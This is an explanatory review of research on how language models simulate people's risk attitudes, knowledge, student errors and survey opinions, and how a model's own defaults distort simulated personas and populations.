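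Of the persona studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model's default risk attitude overrides the character's. It does not prove this, because Liu and colleagues did not measure the models' choices without a persona. Small models may also have trouble with long lists of sums to accept or reject, so each model's figures could reflect how it handles the list. The prompt also stated the expected value of each gamble, which may explain OLMo's risk neutrality.

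Personality descriptions have a clearer effect. Hartley and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas built from the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, at several strengths. A persona low in conscientiousness, for example, was "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy". Openness to experience mattered most for risk-taking. Its strength correlated with α at 0.63, so more open personas took more risks for gains, as more open people do.

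However, no personality made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains in absolute terms. It could play characters more cautious than its neutral default but not bolder ones. This limit is consistent with projection, but the simulations may also be accurate, since a very open person can take more risks than her neighbours and still prefer a sure $50 to a 50% chance of $100. We can't distinguish these explanations without data from people who match the personas.

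The older GPT-4-Turbo got the overall relationship backwards, with more open characters taking fewer risks for gains. Within the low levels of openness, and within the high ones, its choices followed the expected pattern, with more open characters taking more risks. The prompts for low and high levels used different words, such as "socially conservative" and "socially progressive", so the model may have been responding to those words rather than to openness in general. Its error is therefore a faulty association rather than projection.

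Personas can also have too much effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had people and models play a simplified race to develop AI, in which each player chose a safe or unsafe action. The people first took a paid gambling test. Whatever their attitude to risk in that test, they chose the unsafe action between 49% and 62% of the time. When the prompt assigned a risk attitude to a model, the label strongly affected its play, even after the researchers accounted for the actual risk in the game. A model that plays a risk-lover as reckless in every situation exaggerates how much the trait affects real behaviour. The paper calls the comparison exploratory because the model data came from a separate experiment.

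### Cautious answers without human reasons

The St. Petersburg game shows how an apparently human attitude can hide an entirely different way of choosing. A player flips a coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of winning 2ⁿ dollars is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value:

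(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone who maximised expected value would pay any price to play, but people usually offer only a few dollars.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg coin-flip game. In the main setting with random sampling, 26 gave a finite sum, and the median was $10. The researchers then capped the game at 20 flips, which reduced its expected value to $21. The cap only removes the largest prizes, so the shorter game cannot be worth more than the original. Yet 26 of the 28 models now bid in line with the expected value. Something other than risk aversion must have kept their bids low in the original game, perhaps that a small number is the usual answer to this famous puzzle.

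The shorter game suggests that most of these models follow expected value whenever it gives a usable number. A researcher who used only the original game would have concluded that they were cautious by default.

Huang and colleagues tried to change this by adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt. They classified whether the models' answers followed a human pattern when the game, the player's wealth or the player's job changed. The added sentence raised the number of human-like patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 did not change category. When the prompt named a job, only four to six of the 28 models, depending on the sampling setting, raised their bids steadily as the player changed from a farm-produce sorter to a nurse to a computer systems manager.

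When a model keeps bidding the expected value after the prompt asks it to be human, the bids may reflect its default. They could also reflect a prediction that humans would calculate the expected value, or the five-word instruction may have had little effect. The bids do not show which explanation is right. Huang and colleagues also took their definition of a human pattern from earlier research and did not test people on the same prompts.

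### When a risk attitude changes the colour of a phone case

A persona can produce the right risk choices and still spoil an experiment by changing choices that have nothing to do with risk. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to play users who differed only in one trait, such as their attitude to risk, and then gave them an unrelated choice. In one question, they chose between a "vivid tangerine" and a "muted pewter" phone case with the same price, fit and grip. Models that played risk-loving users tended to choose brighter colours.

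A model is not necessarily wrong to predict different colour choices for risk-loving and cautious users when the prompt leaves their taste in colours open. Ren and colleagues therefore added a sentence saying either that the user strongly preferred one kind of colour or that she had no consistent preference. They measured the difference between the two personas' probabilities of choosing an option. If a risk-lover picks tangerine 70% of the time and a cautious user 40%, the difference is 0.30. A user with no consistent preference may choose one colour more often than the other, but her attitude to risk should not affect the choice. The researchers counted any difference above 0.15 as a failure.

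Ren and colleagues tested five open models on 477 artificial decision problems ("worlds"). With a stated colour preference, 0% to 3.6% of the worlds failed, depending on the model. With a statement that the user had no preference, 37.7% to 76.3% failed. They call this difference the neutrality gap. It also appeared when the persona's patience changed and the unrelated choice concerned sounds or screen layouts, so it does not depend only on a link between daring people and bright colours.

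The gap can distort the result a researcher wants to measure. In another experiment, the models played high-risk and low-risk investors who chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt said the investor had no colour preference and the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, the high-risk persona was 95.0 percentage points more likely than the low-risk persona to choose it. When the researchers swapped the colours, the difference fell to 69.5 points. The effect came from three of the five models, while the other two showed little or none.

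Two of the models with large distortions, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 2 27B, correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference, so they had not misread the prompt. A researcher who checked a persona by asking the model to describe it would have missed the distortion.

This kind of spillover is not projection, because the choices of risk-loving and cautious users diverged according to what the model associates with each persona. If the model had imposed its own taste in colours, it would have pushed both towards the same phone case.

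### Blocking the spillover

Ren and colleagues traced the spillover to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier words as it processes later ones. The description of the user's risk attitude could change how the model processed the sentence about having no colour preference, or the model could draw on that description directly while comparing the phone cases.

Blocking the route through the neutral sentence did not reliably reduce the spillover, and on average increased it. Blocking the direct route reduced it by 72.1% to 87.8%. The model encodes that the user has no colour preference, but still uses her risk attitude when it processes the options.

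The model also uses the same route when the risk attitude should matter. The researchers blocked attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, starting with those that contributed most to the spillover. The table shows average results for the five models.

| Intervention | Difference in unrelated choices | Intended effect on risk choices kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | about 100% |
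| Block the top 20% of attention heads | 0.096 | 51.8% |
| Block all heads on the direct route | 0.065 | 2.9% |
| Insert the signal of a stated colour preference | 0.018 | 97.8% |

The last intervention replaced the information the model drew from the neutral sentence with information from a sentence stating a preference. This nearly eliminated the spillover, but only by giving the user a preference she was not supposed to have.

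A strong preference leaves little room for anything else to change the choice. Suppose that a love of risk multiplies the odds of choosing tangerine by 4.5 and caution divides them by 4.5. If the odds start out even, the risk-loving user chooses tangerine 82% of the time and the cautious user 18%. If a stated love of bright colours has already raised the odds to 400 to 1, both choose it about 99% of the time or more. The model still associates risk-taking with bright colours, but the association now has almost no effect on how often each user chooses tangerine.

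More detailed prompts did not solve the problem either. Between 40.5% and 71.1% of the worlds still failed when the personas included rich life stories. Stating a taste for muted colours also made some models take fewer risks when they played risk-lovers. In Qwen3 32B, this reduced the intended effect on risk choices to about 82% of its original size.

Qwen2.5 32B had the smallest spillover in the attention experiments, at 0.188, but Ren and colleagues found that this was partly because it strongly favoured certain options whichever persona it played. A test that only compares personas with each other gives such a model a good score, even though its default preferences may be overriding both personas. To detect projection, a researcher would also have to compare each persona's choices with the model's choices without a persona.

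## Knowledge and ability that the simulated person lacks

A model can in principle simulate a bus driver by choosing more cautiously than it does by default, because her attitude to risk may differ from the model's only in degree. Simulating someone who knows less is harder. The model has to keep a fact or method out of its answers even though its weights or prompt contain it, and telling it to be ignorant doesn't remove that information. The failure is also easier to miss than a poor simulation of an expert, because it produces good answers, which the model's training rewarded.

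*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils built for teacher training. One pupil, a third-grader called Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so he works out 325 − 74 as 351 instead of 251. According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), early simulated students had such errors built in as explicit rules. A language model simulating Raphael can borrow from the next column and has to avoid doing so in every problem, whereas a program with only his rule could not borrow at all.

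A simulator can give Raphael a fact he has never learned, a skill he has not mastered, or a style of reasoning he would not use, such as a tidy explanation of his own mistake. Facts are the simplest case. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) point out in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* that a model either states a fact or does not, while a skill covers many problems and a student may have mastered only part of it.

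### Invented twins for real products

Knowledge leakage occurs when facts that the simulated person could not know affect the simulated answer. It is hard to detect in opinion surveys because their questions have no correct answers. Suppose a model simulates a person who has never heard of psyllium husk, a food supplement, and rates it 4 out of 7. The rating may reflect information about the supplement in the model's training data, or the model may rate everything unfamiliar to the simulated person near the middle.

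*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) used invented names to separate these possibilities. The researchers paired each obscure real item with a similar-looking name that refers to nothing, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, and had the same persona rate both. Rating habits should affect both scores equally, but stored facts can affect only the real item's score. The researchers generated 1,158 candidate names and discarded 697 that at least one tested model claimed to recognise. They ended up with 178 pairs, 88 based on real items with a favourable record and 90 on real items with an unfavourable one.

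Five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models played 18 poorly informed people. In the main condition, the prompt also stated that the person had never heard of the item. When two of the models were asked directly about 24 real items in a separate test, neither claimed to know an item in any of its 96 answers. Yet the personas rated favourable real items 0.32 points above their twins on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The gap appeared in all five models, and 72 of the 88 favourable items scored higher than their twins.

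The results for each kind of item show that bad news leaks too, although the average gap for unfavourable items was only 0.08 and not significant.

| Kind of item | Real minus twin, favourable record | Real minus twin, unfavourable record |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.29 | −0.57 |
| Food additives | +0.51 | −0.15 |
| Skincare | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| Supplements | +0.33 | +0.18 |
| Brands | +0.51 | +0.63 |
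| Civic organisations | +0.05 | +0.24 |

The question about household chemicals asked how safe they were, and hazardous real chemicals scored below their twins. The question about brands asked how likely the person was to buy from the company, and real companies with a bad record scored above companies that do not exist. Lee and colleagues suggest that two effects are at work. Familiarity, f, raises the rating of any real item, while the content of the facts, s, raises the rating of good items and lowers that of bad ones:

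favourable gap = f + s, unfavourable gap = f − s.

This makes f half the sum of the two gaps and s half their difference. For household chemicals, f is −0.14 and s is 0.43, so content dominates. For brands, f is 0.57 and s is −0.06, so familiarity dominates. The calculation assumes that good and bad facts have equally strong effects. The cause of the reversal also remains uncertain, because Lee and colleagues grouped the items by question only after seeing that the average was near zero, and because the kind of item changed along with the question.

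The experiment has no human baseline. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", because a husk is a familiar part of a plant. The invented names carry similar hints. With no persona assigned, the models rated the twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than the twins of unfavourable items, although the names were meaningless. The 0.32-point gap is consistent with the models projecting their own knowledge, but some of it may be guesswork that a real respondent would share. The gap is also small for this scale. Expert personas, who could use what the models knew, rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones.

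### Exams that models find too easy

Skill is easier to check, because exam questions have right answers and real students' results show how hard each question is. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) gave 21 models questions from four exams. In one task, the models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how difficult students would find it. In the other, they answered the questions themselves.

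| Exam | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solved | Average correlation of estimated with real difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 70.4% | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 22.1% | 0.30 |
| SAT reading and writing | 25.5% | 0.29 |
| SAT maths | 32.2% | 0.41 |

Asking the models to answer as a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT maths fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and GPT-4.1's score on the medical exam rose from 89.5% to 90.6%.

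The models also underestimated the questions' difficulty, especially the more advanced models, as we would expect if capable models projected their ability onto students. But a model that judged difficulty by its own experience should also rate the questions it gets wrong as harder than the ones it gets right. When a question a model got wrong was compared with one it got right, the model rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, against 50% by chance. The stronger models' estimates agreed with one another more than with the students' results. A mistaken view of what people find hard, shared by these models, explains this better than projection on individual questions, although projection could still have lowered the estimates overall.

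*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used a reading test taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The texts contained everything needed to answer, so the test depended little on outside facts. The pupils in the comparison group averaged 68.7%. Six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Stronger models were further from the pupils, with GPT-4o mini scoring 95.8% and GPT-5.4 scoring 97.4%.

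The high average is weak evidence of projection, because even a simulator with perfect knowledge of children could score this high. If 70% of pupils answer each question correctly, the most common answer to every question is the right one, and a simulator that always gives the most common answer scores 100%. Balog and Bakken sampled the models' answers with some randomness, but at a setting that still favours the most likely answer.

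How hard each question was for the simulated fifth-graders only weakly matched how hard it was for real pupils. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.33, partly because the simulated pupils made so few mistakes. When the real pupils were split into two halves, question difficulty for one half correlated at 0.90 with difficulty for the other. Random guessing reached 0.41, probably because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for both guessers and children.

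Matching the pupils' number of mistakes did not solve this. Balog and Bakken told two models to answer 65% to 70% of the questions correctly. Llama 3.3 70B mostly did not follow the instruction, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about 7 points of the pupils' average. Balog and Bakken also changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched the pupils'. The rank correlation with real difficulty then fell below 0.1, because random errors are unrelated to which questions children find hard.

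### How a student sounds

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with ten university students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. The data contain 630 remarks. GPT-4.1 read what a student had just said and produced the next remark in the role of a novice. After a student had said only "Two atoms", it began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and reconstructed the whole problem.

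Borchers and colleagues scored how close in meaning each remark was to the text before it. GPT-4.1's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' own, on a scale where identical meaning scores 1. Adding the problem and the tutoring program's feedback to the prompt raised the difference to 0.44. The simulated thinking became even smoother relative to real thinking, although the remarks also became slightly more similar to what the student said next.

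The researchers suggest that training text contains many polished solutions and few records of people struggling. If so, GPT-4.1 has a wrong idea of how students talk, and its own way of reasoning may play no part in the error. The comparison doesn't test this, because it didn't vary how GPT-4.1 itself reasons to see whether the simulated student changed too. The prompt was also deliberately minimal and did not describe how novices think.

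Simulated children also show too much awareness of their own mistakes, which Xu and colleagues call metacognition leakage. They distinguish it from knowledge leakage, in which the child uses facts or methods outside the assigned profile. Raphael, for example, was supposed to subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. When a teacher asked him how many apples would remain if she took 30 from 325, that rule should have given 315, but the simulator gave the correct answer, 295. In another exchange, the simulator responded to the offer of a hint by explaining that it had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time, but a child who could describe the error that precisely would probably have stopped making it.

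Xu and colleagues analysed 130 conversations between teachers and simulated children. Knowledge leakage accounted for 67% of departures from the child's profile in the subtraction task, 55% in a science task and 37% in an addition task for first-graders. Metacognition leakage accounted for 8% to 12%. The researchers chose conversations with at least one departure, so these figures do not show how often the problem occurs.

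The researchers then recreated situations in which a simulated child had shown too much competence. GPT-5.3, which had produced the original mistakes, broke Raphael's profile again in 62% of trials when its prompt contained only the teacher's question, and in 90% when the prompt also included the earlier conversation. In the science task, the figures were 22% and 47%. Testing a simulated student with isolated questions can therefore make it look more faithful to its profile than it would be in a lesson. More capable models generally did better, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in conversation when they set it to reason at length.

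Raphael's profile states his false rule, so the simulator did not lack evidence about him. It may have had trouble applying the rule, or it may have worked out his wrong answer but given the correct one anyway.

### Failing to predict an error or failing to perform it

A simulated student can score too high for two reasons. The model may wrongly predict that the student will succeed, or it may correctly predict that she will fail but still default to the right answer. To tell these apart, researchers need tasks in which the model can predict a mistake without having to make it.

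Borchers and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate the probability that a chemistry student would get the next step right. The students succeeded about 36% of the time, but the estimates averaged 69%, and 83% when the model had the full context. A tendency to give correct answers can't explain this, because the model did not have to solve anything. But when it had to answer yes or no, it predicted success in only 42% of cases, or 56% with the full context, so much of the overestimate depended on the form of the answer. The model could not reliably tell which steps students would get right in either form. The overestimates are consistent with projection, but also with a general assumption that students succeed.

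*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found similar evidence when it tested 41 open models on stories in which a character may or may not know where an object is. The character's knowledge affected the models' predictions much less than it affected people's. Models that projected their own knowledge would show this weaker effect, but so would models that had not followed the story.

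*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports the opposite combination, a correct belief and a wrong performance. In one of its 480 scenes, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion then asks the character what they said. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often replies named the fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they named the fact from the twin, so that lucky guesses cancel out.

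Across 11 open models of up to 40 billion parameters, this difference was 67 percentage points for foreign speech and 72 for speech the character could not hear. When Zhang asked separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the models were right in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where the models answered correctly, the difference was still 68 points. For example, one character said it couldn't understand a word but still mentioned "something about the parking lot."

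When Zhang changed only the information available to the model, the character's words changed too. The same test revealed projection in the students who predicted how Tom's friend would take his message. Zhang's result is stronger evidence than the comparison of real and invented products because the character, the question and the stated limits on her knowledge all stayed the same. Most of the models could identify what the character had missed, so the error was in how they played her. Part of it may come from a habit of answering questions, since the difference was 82 points when the companion asked what the mechanics had said but 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. In four models, hidden facts also shifted the character's choice of where to search by 49 to 63 points.

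Models can learn to stay within these limits. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 hardly ever used hidden facts, and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely did, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a difference of up to 36 points. The better results can be fragile, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's difference rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the layout and wording of the prompt but not what the character could hear.

Asking the open models to write the character's line as the author of the scene, instead of speaking as her, lowered the difference by only 6 points. Moving to the third person is therefore not enough if the model still writes the line immediately. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had the model first predict what a student knows, where she will go wrong and how confident she will be, and then write her answer within those limits.

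One problem asks for the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The answer is 12, because the whole trip is 600 metres in 50 minutes. The model predicted that a real student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The student did get the question wrong, but all three role-playing versions of the same model answered 12. Predicting the error requires knowing the correct solution, which a role-player has to suppress.

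Real students averaged 39% on the science section of Brazil's national school exam. A model role-playing the students averaged about 82%, while the system with the prediction step averaged 38%. When Jiang and colleagues removed that step but kept the student's record and profile, the average rose to 80%. This suggests that the model could identify when students were likely to fail but did not use that information when it only role-played them.

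The system was much better at predicting how many questions students would miss than which ones. It correctly predicted whether a student's answer was right or wrong for 63% of the Brazilian answers, but predicting failure every time would have been correct for 61%. In a Chinese maths dataset, it was correct for 75%, while predicting success every time would have been correct for 83%. Role-play also erred in the opposite direction there, with simulated third-graders scoring about 50% when the real ones scored 83%. The model may be adding mistakes because it associates them with children, since projecting its own ability would not make simulated children score lower than real ones.

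Prompts can also overcome a model's tendency to answer correctly. Apartsin and colleagues told Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o which areas of school maths a student had mastered and which she had not. Instructions combined with examples worked far better than either alone. Claude's accuracy in the missing areas fell to 7.6% of its normal level on fourth-grade questions and 16.2% on fifth-grade ones, while its accuracy in other areas stayed near normal. But the questions had four options, so a student who guessed would get about 25% right. To score far below that, Claude probably had to identify the right answer and avoid it. A real student with a consistent misconception could also score below chance, but the researchers did not compare Claude's errors with those of real students.

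A model can also know that a student will fail without knowing which mistakes she will make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of programming bugs until researchers described the common ones and how often they occur. GPT-4 could make the errors but did not predict the right mix unaided. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) trained models on artificial examples of mistakes. The models became better at giving the wrong answer that a particular misconception produces and at identifying the misconception behind a wrong answer. Identifying a misconception doesn't require a model to make a mistake itself, so the improvement on that task shows that the models' knowledge of students' errors had been incomplete too.

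To compare forecasting and role-play directly, a researcher could ask one model what percentage of pupils will answer a question correctly, then have it play 100 pupils with different records. Suppose the true figure is 70%. If the model forecasts 70% but 98 of its simulated pupils answer correctly, it has failed to reproduce errors that it expected. If it forecasts 98%, its belief about pupils is wrong. To find out whether projection caused that belief, the researcher would need a version of the missing test described earlier that changes the model's skill at the subject instead of its attitude to risk.

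## One model playing a whole population

A researcher who wants 100 simulated pupils or 2,000 simulated voters usually has one model play them all. Any bias towards that model's own way of choosing then affects the whole population, shifting its average and making its members more alike.

Suppose person i has risk aversion rᵢ, the model's default is d, and the model projects onto everyone with the same weight w, the share of each prediction that comes from the model itself. The simulated person then has

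simulated rᵢ = (1 − w) × rᵢ + w × d.

The average and the variance of the simulated population follow directly:

simulated mean = (1 − w) × true mean + w × d,

simulated variance = (1 − w)² × true variance.

The default adds nothing to the variance because it is the same for everyone. If a population has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model gives its default of 0.1 a weight of w = 0.4, the simulated mean is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 and the simulated standard deviation is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 64%.

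The distortion is largest at the extremes. If risk aversion r follows a bell curve, about 21% of the real people have an r above 1, but only about 2% of the simulated ones do. An insurer using the simulation to look for very cautious customers would conclude that they hardly exist. The model still puts everyone in the right order, and the correlation between real and simulated values is 1, so a researcher who checked only the correlation would miss the error.

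### Why more respondents do not help

The simulated mean in this example is 0.20 too low. Increasing the sample from 100 simulated people to 10,000 reduces the random error around that mean from about 0.03 to 0.003, but does not correct the bias. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) finds that in real simulations, too, extra synthetic responses reduce the simulation noise but not the mismatch with people.

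A random sample of n real people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which matches the simulation's error of 0.20 when n is about 6. An unlimited number of simulated people therefore estimates this mean about as accurately as six real ones. Sixteen real people would come closer than the simulation 89% of the time. *Synthetic social data* (2025) made this kind of comparison with six models and found that random samples of 16 people were closer to the population's average in more than 86% of cases, and samples of 128 in 97.6%.

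Averaging removes errors only when they differ from person to person. Say that each simulated answer has a typical error of size s, and that any two people's errors on the same question have a correlation of ρ. The average of n answers then has an error variance of

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Simulated people have correlated errors because they all share one default. If the correlation ρ is 0.25, averaging even an infinite sample leaves half the typical error of a single answer. Using several models would help if their defaults differed, but in a recent experiment, six models mostly leaned in the same direction.

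### Taking the persona away

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt so far to separate a persona's contribution from the model's. They took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts, stopped each one past the middle, and had a single model play all the main characters from there. They repeated this with six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A long card described each character's traits, relationships, secrets and goals.

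Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, the researchers replayed that moment with the card replaced by one sentence, "You are a character in this story". They kept her name, location and factual memories, and the story so far. They did this for all 3,846 decision points to show the model's default in the same situation.

A separate judge model then placed both actions on a five-step scale: give way, hold, press on, oppose openly, or cross a line (for example, by threat or theft). It also read the card without seeing what the character did and named the step the persona called for, plus a neighbouring step if the card clearly supported one.

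The main results cover the 2,824 points where interviews had confirmed that the character still knew who she was. At about three in four of these points, the default action was already within the persona's range. At 7% to 18%, depending on the model, the default was outside that range and the persona moved the action into it. At another 6% to 11%, the character took the default action even though it didn't fit her card, which is the closest thing to projection in the data.

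Characters stayed within their persona's range at 80% to 86% of points. A role-play test that counted only this would credit the persona with many choices the model would have made anyway. The 7% to 18% found by removing the persona is a lower bound on its influence. Characters with persona cards had produced the story up to that point, so a persona that had already shaped the scene may seem to have no effect when the researchers remove it. Zhang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the true share could be anywhere from this lower bound to the 80% to 86%.

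They describe each choice as the product of two factors:

chance of an action ∝ q(action) × m(action).

Here q is how strongly the persona calls for the action, and m is the model's tendency to produce that action whichever persona it plays. Suppose a persona card favours a threat over waiting by 4 to 1, while the model favours waiting by 8 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 8, so the character makes the threat a third of the time. If m were zero for threats, no card could produce one. Removing the card makes q roughly equal for all actions, so the differences in how often they occur come mainly from m.

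The averaging formula at the start of this section is a special case of this product. Let the persona's pull on, say, a bid be a bell curve around the character's true value with variance s², and let the model's pull be a bell curve around its default with variance t². Multiplying the two gives a bell curve centred on (1 − w) × true value + w × default, with

w = s² / (s² + t²).

With s² = 2 and t² = 3, w is 0.4. A more precise card with s² = 1 lowers it to 0.25. A vague description therefore gives the model's default more influence. When a description is vague, a good forecaster would instead rely more on what people in general do.

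### A ceiling or a pull to the middle

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's caution limits how far a character will go. Of all points, the default was too weak for the persona's range at one in six and too strong at one in ten. The table compares what the personas called for with what the characters did, across all six models.

| Persona calls for | Share of points | Action matches | Action weaker | Action stronger |
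|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | 4.5% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press on | 52.9% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose openly | 18.3% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross a line | 17.5% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The last row is the evidence for a ceiling, but a miss from either end of the scale can only go towards the middle. Characters missed more often when they should have given way than when they should have crossed a line. This looks more like a pull from both ends towards pressing on by ordinary means, which the averaging formula would predict if the default were in the middle of the scale. Labelling mistakes could produce the same pattern, because most of them would land on the most common step. The case for a ceiling is strongest for GPT-5.5, which followed only 64% of the calls to cross a line, compared with 79% to 87% for the others.

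All these figures depend on the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers labelled 300 decision points themselves, and the judge agreed with their majority at least as well as they agreed with one another. That is a modest standard, since their chance-corrected agreement about what a persona called for was 0.51, where 1 is perfect. On a subset that deliberately included many disagreements, the estimated share of choices influenced by the persona was 18% using the human labels and 25% using the judge's.

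All six models also made the stories darker, less intense, less warm and less resolved than the originals on average. Of 240 replays, seven ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 originals resolved their central conflict. GPT-5.5 changed the stories in the same direction when it played them without any cards, and went further on intensity and resolution, so the cards offset part of its default. The comparison is good evidence that the models share a tendency, but weak evidence that this tendency differs from how people behave, because authors are expected to resolve their plots and real people often leave conflicts open.

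How much a default distorts a population also depends on where the default lies within it. A default in the middle would mainly narrow the population, whereas one at the edge would also shift the average. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of three open models as they played 275 roles. The main dimension along which roles differed ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. On the other main dimensions it was nearer the middle. These dimensions describe characters in general, not attitudes to risk, but they show that a model's default need not be typical of the characters it plays.

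### Simulated survey samples

Simulated populations have the longest history in survey research. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, trace the idea to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in a US election survey and called the method silicon sampling. The model's answers reproduced the overall pattern of opinion. In the same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models' own opinions were closest to those of younger and more liberal people. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied much less than real ones.

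Newer models have not solved this. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 play each of 2,012 Singaporeans 30 times. The prompt gave 14 facts about each person, such as age, job and religion, and the model answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics. Its mean answer to a question was off by 0.40 standard deviations on average, the same relative error as in the worked example. It did much worse on spread, with a standard deviation only 24% of the real one. On eight questions, the simulated Singaporeans did not differ at all. Putting every question into a single prompt made little difference.

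The table shows five of the ethical questions, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), with standard deviations in brackets.

| Behaviour | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.33 (1.11) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 (2.20) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 (2.99) | 5.05 (2.08) |
| Divorce | 4.14 (2.86) | 6.02 (1.24) |
| Death penalty | 4.70 (2.99) | 5.39 (0.64) |

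If projection alone caused these differences, the model's default could be calculated from the averaging formula. For homosexuality, the simulated spread is 70% of the real one, so w would be 0.30 and the default would have to be about 8.9 to produce a mean of 5.05, which is a believable opinion for a liberal-minded assistant. For the death penalty, w would be 0.79 and the default about 5.6. For theft and benefits fraud, w would be 1.

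A single habit of projecting does not explain why w varies so much between questions, and other explanations fit some rows better. Real Singaporeans' mean answer to the question about theft was 1.33, so at least two thirds of them must have answered 1. A model that always gave the most common answer would therefore produce exactly the simulated figures for that question. The simulated support for the death penalty may reflect a stereotype of a country known for using it. Lam and colleagues did not record what GPT-5.4 answered as itself, so its defaults are unknown.

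### Where the variation goes

Thin personas reduce variation even without projection. Suppose the facts in the prompt explain 20% of the variance in an attitude. If a perfect forecaster gave her best estimate for each description, the standard deviation of her estimates would be about 45% (√0.2) of the real one. To match the real variation, she would have to give different answers for people with identical descriptions, in the right proportions. Her average would still be correct, whereas projection moves the average towards the model's default.

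Ku and colleagues' data from Taiwan show this effect even in statistical models, which have no opinions of their own. They gave three open language models each respondent's answers to 28 political questions and asked them to predict 14 others. The language models' predictions had 67% to 85% of the standard deviation of the real answers. Predictions from a random forest trained on other respondents had 72%, and those from a simpler statistical model that used only demographics had 38%. Ku and colleagues also told the language models how the whole population had answered, which may have helped them spread out their predictions, so the richer personas may not be the only reason Taiwan's figures differ from Singapore's.

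Another possible cause is temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated person. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real people as a second human sample would be.

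Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two US surveys, where lower is better. A program that drew every answer independently from the real distribution, ignoring correlations between opinions, did better, at 1.16 and 1.25. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed no model's score by more than 0.033. It also moved some of the simulated people further from any real person, so most of the extra variety did not match the variety among real people. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested still scored 1.09 to 1.13.

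Three of the six models produced people who clustered around typical respondents, which a bias towards an ordinary default would explain. On the election survey, the other three produced people whose combinations of answers were unusually far from any real respondent's. Kumagae and Kaneko found that a model could fail in either way and still match the real distribution of answers to each question.

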